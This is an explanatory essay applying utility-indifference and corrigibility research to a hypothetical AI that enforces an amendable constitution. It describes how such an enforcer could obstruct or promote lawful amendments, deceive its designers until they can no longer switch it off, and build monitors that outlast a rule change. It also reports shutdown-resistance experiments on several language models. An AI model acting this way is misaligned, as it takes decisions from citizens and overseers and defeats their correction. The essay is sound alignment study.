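# Utility indifference for AI systems that enforce an amendable constitution

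## Why an AI enforcer might resist a lawful amendment

Utility indifference is a way of designing an AI system's goal so that the system gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed it in 2010 for the system's own shutdown. The method may also suit the adoption of a constitutional amendment when an AI system enforces the constitution. Such a system could have a reason to obstruct an amendment even when the people adopting it have every right to do so. Researchers have analyzed the same problem for shutdown and for changes to an AI system's goal, and have proposed possible solutions. Their work does not cover constitutional enforcers, so applying it to them means arguing by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

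### Amendable constitutions and AI enforcement

In the minimal sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a constitution is a set of norms. Most constitutions entrench those norms, which means that amending them takes a more demanding procedure than passing an ordinary law. In the United States, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-fourths of the states, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Constitutionalism* describe entrenchment as almost universal among modern constitutions but perhaps not strictly necessary, since New Zealand's constitution consists almost wholly of ordinary statutes.

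The philosopher Peter Suber (1999) explains in *Amendment* why drafters want constitutional change to be possible but difficult. If a constitution cannot be legally amended, the risk of revolution grows as it becomes outdated. If amendment is too easy, a temporary majority can abolish basic institutions. An amendment clause leaves some of each risk. Whoever enforces the constitution must therefore resist violations and accept amendments, even though both can produce the same visible result, such as a president staying in office longer than the old text allowed.

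Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to produce and enforce law as well as be subject to it. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, designs a constitution for the AI agents that will negotiate over heating, power and comfort on behalf of tenants, owners and grid operators. Ghoroghi defines this constitution as an enumerated, machine-interpretable set of higher-order rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how the parties make and repeal lower-order rules such as tariffs. Amending the constitution takes a more demanding procedure than changing ordinary rules, and machinery separate from the agents enforces it while the system runs.

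In Ghoroghi's worked example, an office building receives a request from the grid to cut its power demand on a summer afternoon, and the building's operating agent proposes to let the rooms warm up. A verifier simulates the plan and finds that the top floor could reach 28.5 degrees Celsius on a pessimistic estimate, above an entrenched ceiling of 28, so it blocks the command before it reaches the cooling plant. It approves a gentler plan with a pessimistic estimate of 27.9 degrees. Under the ordinary rules, the tenants' agent may relax the normal comfort band by one degree if it logs its consent, but changing the ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human sign-off.

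This verifier has no motive to resist an amendment, because it compares each plan with the rules now in its file and does not choose actions to influence which rules will be there later. If the parties lawfully raise the ceiling to 29 degrees, it will compare the next plan with 29. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about how present decisions could shape the very long term, describes a different kind of enforcer. In its scenario, a dominant power gives an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as people in every area) the goal of enforcing a constitution. The military and law-enforcement machines obey that constitution, and the operators keep copies of the original AGI and reload them to check whether later versions have drifted.

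These precautions keep the enforcer's goal from changing by accident. They would also keep it from changing by amendment unless the designers make an exception. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes institutions with such an exception, whose values could depend on certain people's decisions and be stable against everything else. According to the paper, it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable except towards a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. An amendable constitution with an AI enforcer would be an institution of this kind. The designers need to find a goal that makes the enforcer competent at preventing every other kind of change without giving it a reason to prevent lawful amendments.

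### A two-term limit and a proposal for three

A fictional republic's constitution limits each president to two terms (the original rule). The republic has given an AI enforcer the power to vet candidacies and keep anyone who has already served two terms off the ballot. The enforcer can also run monitors, programs that watch official records for attempts to get round the limit, such as a president leaving office in name but still governing through a deputy. The enforcer's goal is that the original rule be obeyed.

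A popular president is now near the end of her second term, and her supporters propose an amendment that would allow three terms (the amended rule). Amendments require a two-thirds vote in the legislature, a majority in a referendum, and publication in the official register. We call the amendment's valid adoption ratification, or A, and write not-A if it is not validly adopted. Whether an adoption is valid can be disputed, but we assume for now that everyone follows the procedure honestly.

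On July 7, 2026, Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed an amendment that lengthens presidential terms from five years to seven and ends the election of the president by popular vote. According to the Human Rights Watch report in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026), the 2013 constitution would have required him to step down in 2028, and the amendment effectively gives him two more years in office. An AI enforcer with a fixed goal would resist any amendment that lowers its score, including ones far more legitimate than this one, where many readers will feel some sympathy for the enforcer. A three-term rule lowers the score by the same amount whether voters adopted it after long and free debate or a ruling party pushed it through.

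### How an enforcer scores an amendment

The standard model of a goal-directed agent is expected-utility maximization. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fulfil the goal better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

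The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. To do this, it needs a consistent ranking of gambles and the ability to predict, at least roughly, what each action leads to, but it doesn't need feelings or a survival instinct.

Let U0 be a utility function that scores how well the enforcer upholds the original rule. Suppose it counts how many of the next ten presidential elections pass without anyone winning a third term. If the amendment fails, the enforcer expects a count of 9.8. If the amendment succeeds and the enforcer applies the new rule, some presidents will legally win third terms, and the expected count drops to 6. If the enforcer only does its ordinary work, the amendment has an even chance of ratification, so the enforcer's expected utility is 0.5 × 9.8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.9.

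Suppose the enforcer can also classify the amendment campaign as a possible attempt to evade the term limit and put the campaign's paperwork through months of extra checks. Suppose too that this would cut the chance of ratification from 50 to 20 per cent, but lose 0.1 in utility because other enforcement work is left undone. The expected utility of the extra checks is 0.8 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 = 8.94, so the enforcer orders them. In general, obstruction raises expected utility whenever the fall in the probability of ratification, multiplied by the gap in expected utility between not-A and A, exceeds the utility lost by obstructing. Here that product is 0.3 × 3.8 = 1.14, and the loss is 0.1.

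### The goal-preservation argument

The arithmetic is an instance of a general argument. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, state it for AI systems whose programmers want to correct them. For most utility functions, an agent fulfils its present function better if it goes on maximizing that function in the future, so it has an incentive to keep the function unchanged. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called this aim goal-content integrity and argued that almost all intelligent agents would share it, whatever else they pursued. For the enforcer, the argument needs four premises:

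1. The enforcer takes whichever available action has the highest expected U0.
2. Ratification would lower expected U0, because the enforcer, or whatever replaces it, would then admit third-term candidates.
3. The enforcer predicts the future well enough to foresee this.
4. Some available action makes ratification less likely, or blunts its effect, at a cost in U0 smaller than the gain.

The enforcer will therefore act against the amendment, even if it misunderstands nothing. It may know that most citizens want a third term to be possible, and that its designers meant it to follow the citizens' wishes. Neither fact affects its utility, because U0 scores only third terms. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that learns what its programmers intended, and add that such an agent has an incentive to deceive those programmers. An enforcer could handle every amendment petition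 faultlessly while officials were able to switch it off, and start obstructing amendments only after they lost that ability.

The premise about available actions varies most between designs. Soares and colleagues observe that a simple program is easy to shut down at the press of a button, but that difficulty begins when a system has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider disabling the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building other systems without one. Ghoroghi's verifier has no such options. The republic's enforcer has several, because the powers it needs to catch evasion of the term limit also let it interfere with the amendment campaign. It could delay paperwork, as above, publish accurate but one-sided reports on the risks of long presidencies, or build monitors that would go on blocking third-term candidates after the law had changed.

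The enforcer's goal so far is arguably badly written, because it ignores the amendment clause, which is part of the constitution. An enforcer loyal to the whole text would apply the two-term rule until ratification and the three-term rule afterwards, and a sensible designer would start there. Let U1 be a second utility function that scores how well the enforcer upholds the amended rule, and let the enforcer maximize U0 if not-A and U1 if A. This uncompensated enforcer will apply the new rule faithfully once it is in force, but beforehand it still compares the two futures. Suppose that the three-term rule is harder to police, because a president with three terms has had longer to appoint loyal officials, and that the enforcer expects to uphold it in nine elections out of ten. The gap between the cases shrinks from 3.8 to 0.8, but the extra checks are still worthwhile, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24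 is more than 0.1. If the three-term rule were easier to police, the gap would change sign and the enforcer would gain by helping the amendment pass.

Soares and colleagues prove that if an agent with a shutdown button expects too little utility after shutdown, there are cases in which it gives up utility to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it expects too much, cases in which it gives up utility to cause the press. Part of the reason an enforcer might have a similar stake in an amendment is that multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged. The meaning of the current and amended rules therefore does not settle how many points of U1, the utility function for the amended rule, are worth one point of U0, the function for the current rule. A designer who combines the two functions in a single agent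 has to choose, and almost any choice gives the enforcer a stake in the vote. Utility indifference removes that stake by adding a compensation to U1 that makes the enforcer's expected utility the same whether or not the amendment passes.

Designers could instead leave the enforcer's stake in place and penalize each delayed petition or misleading report. Soares and colleagues reject penalties as a way to prevent deception and manipulation. An agent facing a penalty still gains from the forbidden result, so it has reason to look for methods that the designers' definition of the offence doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider this search a sign of bad design, even if it is likely to fail. That seems especially right for an enforcer, whose daily work is finding the loopholes that clever people use.

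### Objections from the shutdown debate

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the parallel argument about shutdown. In the version he examines, self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it and therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Defenders use this argument to show that it is difficult to build competent agents that would shut down on request when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad finds that showing this requires much stronger premises than they usually supply.

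One of his objections concerns agents with many goals. Staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so we cannot predict what the agent will do on balance without assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them. For example, an enforcer that cared about the two-term limit but cared more about citizens' right to amend their constitution might leave the campaign alone. The objection is weaker here because the designers supply the missing assumption. They build the enforcer to care about enforcement above all, because they do not want other considerations to stop it from applying the rule. The argument about amendments also does not need the claim that self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals, because it concerns a single goal and a proposal aimed directly at it.

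Thorstad also objects that the usual argument does not specifically address catastrophes. An existential catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent might well accept shutdown to avoid one. This objection is important to the claim he is attacking but has very little bearing on the enforcer, since an amendment need not threaten anything larger than the old rule. If an enforcer quietly decided which amendments could succeed, that would be a serious failure of constitutional government even if nobody was physically harmed.

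The third objection answers a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who showed that, under six assumptions about preference and choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably act to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad replies that agents can have conditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Likewise, a request to shut down can change an agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. It also changes the agent's options, since resisting a request differs from carrying on when nobody has asked.

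This reply applies better to the republic after ratification than before it. The uncompensated enforcer already has the right conditional preference, which is to uphold the amended rule given A. But during the campaign, the people have not yet asked for anything through the procedure that counts, and this is when the enforcer gains from obstruction. The appeal to evidence also assumes that the enforcer treats votes as information about what it ought to enforce. U0 is a fixed score for a fixed rule, so a referendum result gives the enforcer no new information about it. A designer could add a preference for leaving the procedure alone, and Thorstad thinks agents that care about human preferences would have something like it. However, it is difficult to specify that preference without creating one more penalty with loopholes.

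His objections therefore narrow the goal-preservation argument from AI systems in general to enforcers that maximize a fixed score and have the means to influence the outcome. The argument still shows that such an enforcer will resist any amendment that would lower its score by more than resisting would.

### Evidence from shutdown tests

Experiments on resistance to amendments would be the best evidence, but the relevant tests so far concern shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose figures Thorstad reports, gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that they would soon be shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3,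 but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent with a clearer instruction and 2 per cent with one that put shutdown above every other instruction.

Other researchers eliminated the behaviour with clearer instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar 2025 test on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7 per cent of episodes. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the prompt warned that it should allow a shutdown, and to 100 per cent over 1,000 episodes when the prompt clearly put shutdown ahead of the mathematics. The same wording removed resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It worked even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace the one being tested. The team concluded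 that the models had been trying to finish their task under ambiguous instructions, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they noted that Gemini often suspected a trick.

This explanation is less reassuring for a constitutional enforcer than it sounds. The goal-preservation argument assumes only that an agent acts against whatever interrupts its task, not that it has a drive to survive, and the enforcer's task is to uphold the rule that the amendment would replace. A reader commenting on the team's post made the related point that a model may well recognise that avoiding shutdown helps its task but give more weight to explicit instructions. On that reading, clear instructions outweigh the motive without removing it. Still, the results are good news for enforcers built from similar language models. If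 a plain statement of priority can bring compliance to 100 per cent, designers should obviously include one saying that ratified amendments override the enforcer's current task.

Newer models mostly comply with shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 63,000 cases by inserting shutdown requests into records of software work. The models could check a signature to learn whether a request came from their authorized operator. Overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent across the three collections of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one collection was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, giving unfinished work as the reason.

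Non-compliance rose in most comparisons without the signature check. For Anthropic's Fable 5, it rose from 0 to 23 per cent on one set of tasks. Models that complied readily also tended to obey forgeries: Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests researchers had planted in its data. An enforcer of a constitution would face the same trade-off, because it needs to follow real amendments and ignore counterfeit ones. But a shutdown request in the middle of a programming task is very different from a year-long amendment campaign, and none of these models maximizes an explicit utility function. The tests make it credible that attachment to a task can produce resistance, but they don't measure how often a real enforcer would resist.

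### Six requirements for an enforcer

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it. They list five conditions that the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button should meet. The first five requirements below are those conditions, with ratification replacing the button. The sixth adapts their broader account of corrigibility, under which an agent should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and should preserve its programmers' ability to correct it.

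1. **Enforce the amended rule once it is ratified.** After ratification, the enforcer admits a candidate for a third term and refuses one for a fourth.
2. **Do not prevent ratification.** This excludes the extra checks on the campaign's paperwork, and equally any attempt to frighten voters.
3. **Do not cause ratification.** Thorstad drops the matching condition for shutdown, since he sees no harm in an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe. The case for keeping it is stronger with amendments, because an enforcer that promotes an amendment takes the decision away from the citizens just as surely as one that blocks it.
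4. **Build only sub-agents and successors that follow amendments.** The monitors must change over to the three-term rule as well, and so must any system that later takes the enforcer's place.
5. **Otherwise enforce the original rule fully.** Until ratification, a two-term president stays off the ballot, however likely the amendment is to pass.
6. **Keep the amendment procedure working.** If the official register stops publishing new amendments, the enforcer repairs it or raises the alarm, even though a broken register would suit the original rule well.

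Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five of their conditions. They also found a tension between the condition on sub-agents and the instruction to pursue the original goal in every other respect. The republic's enforcer faces the same tension, because making its monitors amendable takes effort that could go toward catching violations of the two-term limit.

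## How the indifferent enforcer is built

The enforcer is indifferent to the vote only if the compensation exactly cancels its stake in the result, whatever the two rules turn out to be worth.

### What the enforcer stands to gain

This example uses rounder numbers than the election count to make the construction easier to follow. Suppose an enforcer doing only its ordinary work expects 100 points of U0 if the amendment fails and 60 points of U1 if it passes. It estimates the probability of ratification at 0.4. Extra checks on the campaign's paperwork would lower that probability to 0.1, but they would also take time from other enforcement work and so reduce the expected points by 5 whether the amendment passes or fails.

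Leave the vote alone: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84

Obstruct: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91

The uncompensated enforcer therefore obstructs. Now suppose the amended rule is worth 140 points instead of 60, and the enforcer can help the campaign, for example by hurrying its petitions through and publishing flattering reports. Helping raises the probability of ratification from 0.4 to 0.7, and the enforcer again loses 5 points by acting.

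Leave the vote alone: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116

Promote: 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 135 = 123

Giving U1 a more generous scale would be enough to turn the enforcer from an opponent of the amendment into a supporter. In both cases, it gains 7 points by interfering. Interfering subtracts 5 points, so the enforcer gains overall whenever the gap between the two rules' values exceeds 5 / 0.3, or about 16.7 points. It therefore leaves the vote alone only if the amended rule happens to be worth between 83.3 and 116.7 points to it. If it found a method that subtracted only 1 point, that range would narrow to between 96.7 and 103.3.

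The two cases correspond to Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues, which cover agents that expect too little or too much utility after shutdown. Theorem 1 gives a threshold for the fixed utility of shutting down, below which the agent will sacrifice utility to prevent a button press, and Theorem 2 gives a threshold above which it will do so to cause one. In their model, the agent loses this utility only if nobody presses the button. Under that assumption, the two thresholds are 85 and 105 points for the republic's figures.

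Soares and colleagues add that a rough match between the two cases may be enough while manipulation takes a lot of effort, but that the match must get closer as manipulation gets easier. A designer can't rely on a rough match, since a more capable enforcer will probably find easier ways to manipulate.

### Three ways to value both outcomes equally

Utility indifference uses a compensation to give amended and unamended outcomes the same expected utility for the enforcer. A designer told only to make the enforcer value these outcomes equally might instead give both the same fixed score, or build an enforcer that has no preference between them.

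**The same fixed score.** If every outcome scored 100, the enforcer would have no reason to enforce anything. A more workable version keeps U0 as it is and awards 100 points for enforcing the amended rule correctly after ratification, and fewer for enforcing it badly. Soares and colleagues make the corresponding choice in their simplest model, setting the value of shutting down to the most the agent could have obtained if nobody had pressed the button. This works in their model, and at first it works for the republic too. Leaving the vote alone is worth 100 points, obstructing it 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 100 = 95.5, and promoting it 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 100 = 98.5.

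Suppose that a court later closes a loophole through which former presidents had governed by way of their deputies. The original rule becomes easier to uphold, so expected U0 rises to 130, while the score for the amended rule stays at 100. Leaving the vote alone is now worth 118 points and obstructing it 122.5. If the court had instead widened the loophole and expected U0 had fallen to 70, leaving the vote alone would be worth 82 points and promoting the amendment 89.5. Soares and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that starts out indifferent between running and shutting down, then wins a lottery. It now has more to lose from shutting down, so it gains an incentive to prevent its shutdown.

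News alone can have this effect. In an example from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a casino attendant secretly tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. He puts $50 in a red box. The gambler gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, in which case he gets the red one. Both boxes have an expected value of $50, so the gambler doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Once the attendant uncovers the coin, the gambler wants someone to press the button if he sees tails and wants to stop them if he sees heads.

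A fixed score would do no harm if the enforcer had no influence over the vote. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. They prove that if an agent receives a constant payoff whenever such an event happens, the payoff's size doesn't affect its behaviour, because the payoff adds the same amount to the value of every available action. Ratification is riggable, because the enforcer's powers over candidacies and records let it affect the campaign. The fixed score is then multiplied by a probability that depends on what the enforcer does, so the score's size strongly affects which actions the enforcer prefers.

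The essay *The shutdown problem* distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two gambles. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement to one gamble, however slight, makes the agent prefer it. If the agent has a preferential gap, some improvements still leave it without a preference. An enforcer with a preferential gap between the amended and unamended futures might still have no preference after somebody added 5 points to one of them.

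*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why a gap might be necessary. Suppose enforcement of the original rule can go badly or well. The enforcer should spend effort to get from the bad outcome to the good one, but none to move between either outcome and ratification. If ratification were exactly as good as each outcome, the two outcomes would be equally good, and the enforcer would have no reason to work. The essay concludes that the agent's preferences must be incomplete, which means that no single utility function can represent them. Some later designs therefore give up ordinary utility maximization.

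Utility indifference keeps the single utility function and avoids the contradiction by compensating the enforcer so that ratification always has the same expected utility as keeping the original rule. The better the enforcer has done its work, the more both outcomes are worth, so it still has a reason to work but cannot gain by changing the chance of ratification. This relies on the principle that an agent is indifferent to moving probability between two equally good prospects, which Thorstad lists among the assumptions of Thornley's shutdown theorem.

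### Armstrong's construction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI that people do not fully trust, and a guard ready to use a detonator to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard before misbehaving. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably leave both alone, because a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail.

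The easiest way to get this indifference would be to give destruction the same utility as successful defection, but designers who knew the utility of defection exactly would do better to set it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wants a method for goals too complicated for the designers to follow. The republic's designers have a milder version of this problem, since they know what the two rules mean but cannot predict how well each would be upheld in every political situation.

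Armstrong starts from the set of all possible worlds, where a world is a complete course of events, and a utility function u that gives each world a number. X is an event with two possible results, 1 and 0. He sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group E have the same history up to X. Some worlds in the group then have X = 1 (call them E1) and the others X = 0 (E0). U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of these two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in the worlds with X = 1, where

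v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0)

In the republic, let X = 1 stand for ratification, and let u be U1 in worlds with ratification and U0 in worlds without it. Consider the worlds in which the enforcer has done only its ordinary work up to the vote. Suppose the amended worlds among these are of two equally likely kinds, a smooth one worth 75 points and a troubled one worth 45. The amended worlds average 60 and the unamended worlds average 100, so the correction adds 40 to each amended world. The smooth worlds are now worth 115 and the troubled ones 85, with an average of 100. They still differ by 30 points, so after ratification the enforcer has as much reason as before to make the three-term rule work.

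Armstrong proves in Proposition 2.2 that the two averages are equal in every group. In Theorem 2.3, he shows that, before X happens, an agent maximizing v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1. Until then, the agent can't tell the worlds in a group apart, so anything it learns rules out whole groups, never just the amended or unamended part of one. He also proves that the averages stay equal when several groups are combined. The agent can therefore begin with a coarse picture of the possible worlds and refine it later without undoing its earlier corrections. People who have only a simplified version of the utility function can use the same fact as a check by confirming that the two averages are equal, which might be useful to a constitutional court.

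A referendum is less suitable than the events Armstrong recommends, such as a quantum measurement or a coin toss in a chaotic environment. He chooses these partly so that the probability stays constant, whereas opinion polls shift the probability of an amendment from week to week. He also wants to prevent the agent from discovering in advance that X = 0 is impossible, since the correction would then average over impossible worlds and divide zero by zero. If the amendment is heading for a landslide win, the enforcer has to estimate, with little evidence, how well the original rule would fare in the very unlikely event that the amendment failed.

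Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, deals with this by sending the signal for a change through a random process that very occasionally blocks it. The republic could do the same with the notice that tells the enforcer about a ratified amendment. The small chance of a blocked notice would keep the comparison well defined even if the result of the vote was certain. However, there would also be a tiny chance that a genuine amendment never reached the enforcer.

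### The compensation formula

Soares and colleagues put a variant of this technique into a three-step model. The steps are as follows, with ratification in place of the button.

1. The enforcer chooses an action a, such as doing its ordinary work, ordering extra checks or promoting the amendment.
2. The citizens ratify the amendment or reject it, and the enforcer observes the result, o. The enforcer's action may have changed the probability of ratification, P(A | a).
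3. The enforcer chooses a second action b, such as admitting or refusing a candidate for a third term.

The enforcer's utility function combines U0 and U1:

U(a, o, b) = U0(a, o, b) if not-A

U(a, o, b) = U1(a, o, b) + f(a) if A

The compensation term is

f(a) = E[U0 | not-A; a] − E[U1 | A; a]

where E[U0 | not-A; a] is the expected value of U0 if the enforcer takes action a and the amendment fails, and E[U1 | A; a] is the expected value of U1 if it takes action a and the amendment passes. The first part is a bonus. It pays the enforcer what it would have expected from the original rule, and so removes the motive to prevent ratification. The second part is a penalty equal to what the enforcer expects to get from the amended rule, and it removes the motive to cause ratification. In Armstrong's terms, all the worlds that begin with the same action form one group, and f(a) is the correction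 U(E0) − U(E1) for that group.

In the original model, the second utility function rewards shutting down. The proofs of the theorems below do not depend on what this function rewards, so U1 can replace it as long as ratification is neither certain nor impossible after any available action. Soares and colleagues did not make this substitution.

The enforcer can work out its second action, b, before it knows f(a). It chooses b by maximizing U, which contains f(a), but f(a) is fixed by then, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best. The enforcer therefore picks whichever b gives the highest U1. From this it can work out how well it will score under U1, which it needs to calculate f(a), so the definition isn't circular. The same reasoning gives Theorem 3, which in the republic's terms states that an enforcer that observes ratification acts exactly like one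 that maximizes U1.

The main result takes two lines of algebra. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = P(not-A | a) × E[U0 | not-A; a] + P(A | a) × (E[U1 | A; a] + f(a))

Putting in the definition of f(a) cancels the two terms in U1, and the bracket becomes E[U0 | not-A; a]. Both branches then have the same value, and since the two probabilities add up to one,

EU(a) = E[U0 | not-A; a]

The probability of ratification drops out of the calculation, so the enforcer ranks its actions only by how well the original rule would do if the amendment failed. By Theorem 4, the enforcer prefers whichever of two actions has the higher expected U0 given not-A, regardless of how either affects the vote. It won't give up any of that expected U0 to make ratification more or less likely. Theorem 5 follows directly from this result. Until the vote, the enforcer behaves just like a U0-maximizer that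 believes no amendment will come, and it continues as a U0-maximizer if the amendment fails.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game in which a gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one he gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one. If the gambler puts $60 in the red box, he gets $60 however the coin lands. He therefore puts all $100 in the red box and has no reason to tamper with the coin. For the enforcer, the red box corresponds to the original rule without an amendment, and f(a) corresponds to the top-up.

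The estimates in f(a) have to be the enforcer's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that if an agent's model of the world differs from the truth, the designer should calculate the correction using the agent's model. Suppose the republic's designers forecast 100 points for the original rule and 60 for the amended one, so they set the compensation at 40. If the enforcer expects only 40 points from the amended rule, ratification is worth 80 to it after compensation, 20 less than the original rule. The extra checks would then gain it 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 point, so it would order them.

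### The price of changing a goal

An example with money helps show why the compensation takes this form. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can compensate them by giving £9 a day to the malaria charity, rather than the full £10, because the donor's £10 to Oxfam provides the remaining £1 of value. The donor then neither loses nor gains. Fair compensation for a change is the difference in value between the two arrangements, and an AI system with a utility function can receive it directly in utility.

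The same essay corrects its first formula by subtracting the expected value of the new goal, as f(a) does. The first formula compensates the agent for the loss its old goal will suffer, so it measures both expectations by the old goal. Suppose U1 were U0 minus 10 points. The change would not affect what the enforcer did, so the first formula would give it no compensation. But the enforcer would score 10 points lower under U1, and would resist the change for that reason alone. Subtracting the expected value of U1 removes the problem, because any points the designer adds to U1 are subtracted again in the penalty. The designer therefore no longer has to decide how many points of the amended rule are worth one point of the original.

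Armstrong's 2015 paper proves a version of the result for goal changes in general, which resemble an amendment more than shutdown does. Under its assumptions, an agent acts purely on its old goal before the change and purely on its new goal afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The method also covers repeated changes, since each one adds its own compensation and leaves the expected total unchanged. The republic could adopt a three-term rule and later return to two terms, and the enforcer would gain nothing by influencing either vote. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) observes that all the indifference results can be understood as compensatory rewards of this kind.

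Armstrong and O'Rourke work through a model in which the agent's own decisions cause the event that changes its reward. A robot at the door of a concert venue gives wristbands to guests it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. Half the guests are minors, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three. Human staff check 1 per cent of guests, and the robot receives a penalty if they find a mistake.

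If the robot adds up its rewards from the door and the bar, it expects about 0.50 per guest when it goes by appearance and 0.99 when it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. If it receives a corrective reward when it moves to the bar, its choices at the door no longer earn it anything at the bar. Only the penalties still count, and they average 1/300 per guest if it goes by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. The robot therefore goes by appearance, and afterwards serves whoever has a wristband. The enforcer that checks petitions during a campaign and candidates after it is in much the same position.

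### The republic's enforcer with compensation

The extra checks and the promotional effort each subtract 5 points whether or not the amendment passes, so the compensation is the same whichever action the enforcer takes. It is 100 − 60 = 40 if the enforcer leaves the vote alone and 95 − 55 = 40 if it obstructs. When the amended rule is worth 140 points, the compensation is −40 whether the enforcer leaves the vote alone or promotes the amendment.

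| Amended rule worth | Action | Probability of ratification | Uncompensated enforcer | f(a) | Indifferent enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Leave the vote alone | 0.4 | 84 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | Obstruct | 0.1 | 91 | 40 | 95 |
| 140 | Leave the vote alone | 0.4 | 116 | −40 | 100 |
| 140 | Promote | 0.7 | 123 | −40 | 95 |

The uncompensated enforcer interferes in both cases, but the indifferent enforcer doesn't interfere in either, because obstruction or promotion would gain it nothing and lose it 5 points of enforcement work.

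Unlike a fixed score, the compensation also adjusts as events change. If the court closes the loophole and expected U0 rises to 130, f(a) for ordinary work rises from 40 to 70. Ratification and non-ratification are then both worth 130, and obstruction is worth 125. In a real campaign the enforcer would act and learn many times before the vote, and Soares and colleagues note that f would then need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. This would require a great deal of calculation, much of it for situations that never arise.

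Indifference removes the motive to interfere, but the enforcer can still affect the vote as a side effect of its work. Suppose that audits would raise expected U0 given not-A from 100 to 103, but the bad publicity would cut the chance of ratification from 0.4 to 0.3. The enforcer would carry out the audits, because they raise expected U0 given not-A by 3 points and it gives their effect on the vote no weight. And if two ways of wording a report served the original rule equally well but one hurt the campaign, the enforcer would have no reason to avoid that one. A designer who wants the enforcer to break such ties in the citizens' favour has to add a rule for doing so.

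### Which of the six requirements the design meets

The indifferent enforcer meets the requirement to enforce the amended rule once it is ratified, which Theorem 3 guarantees within the model if U1 describes the new rule correctly and the enforcer recognises ratification when it happens. By Theorem 5, it also enforces the original rule fully until ratification, but it does so by behaving as if no amendment will come, which has drawbacks.

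The enforcer only partly meets the requirements not to prevent and not to cause ratification. It will not give up any utility to change the chance of ratification, which rules out the extra checks and the promotional effort in the example. But Soares and colleagues warn that Theorem 4 only seems to satisfy the corresponding conditions for shutdown. Such an agent can still gain by arranging for the button press, or the ratification, to coincide with bad news.

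The enforcer does not meet the other two requirements. Soares and colleagues' Theorem 6 implies that it will not give up any utility, however little, to make its sub-agents and successors follow amendments. It also has no reason to keep the amendment procedure working. Armstrong's 2015 paper acknowledges the equivalent weakness for shutdown and recommends combining indifference with more active measures.

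### The nearest work on law and constitutions

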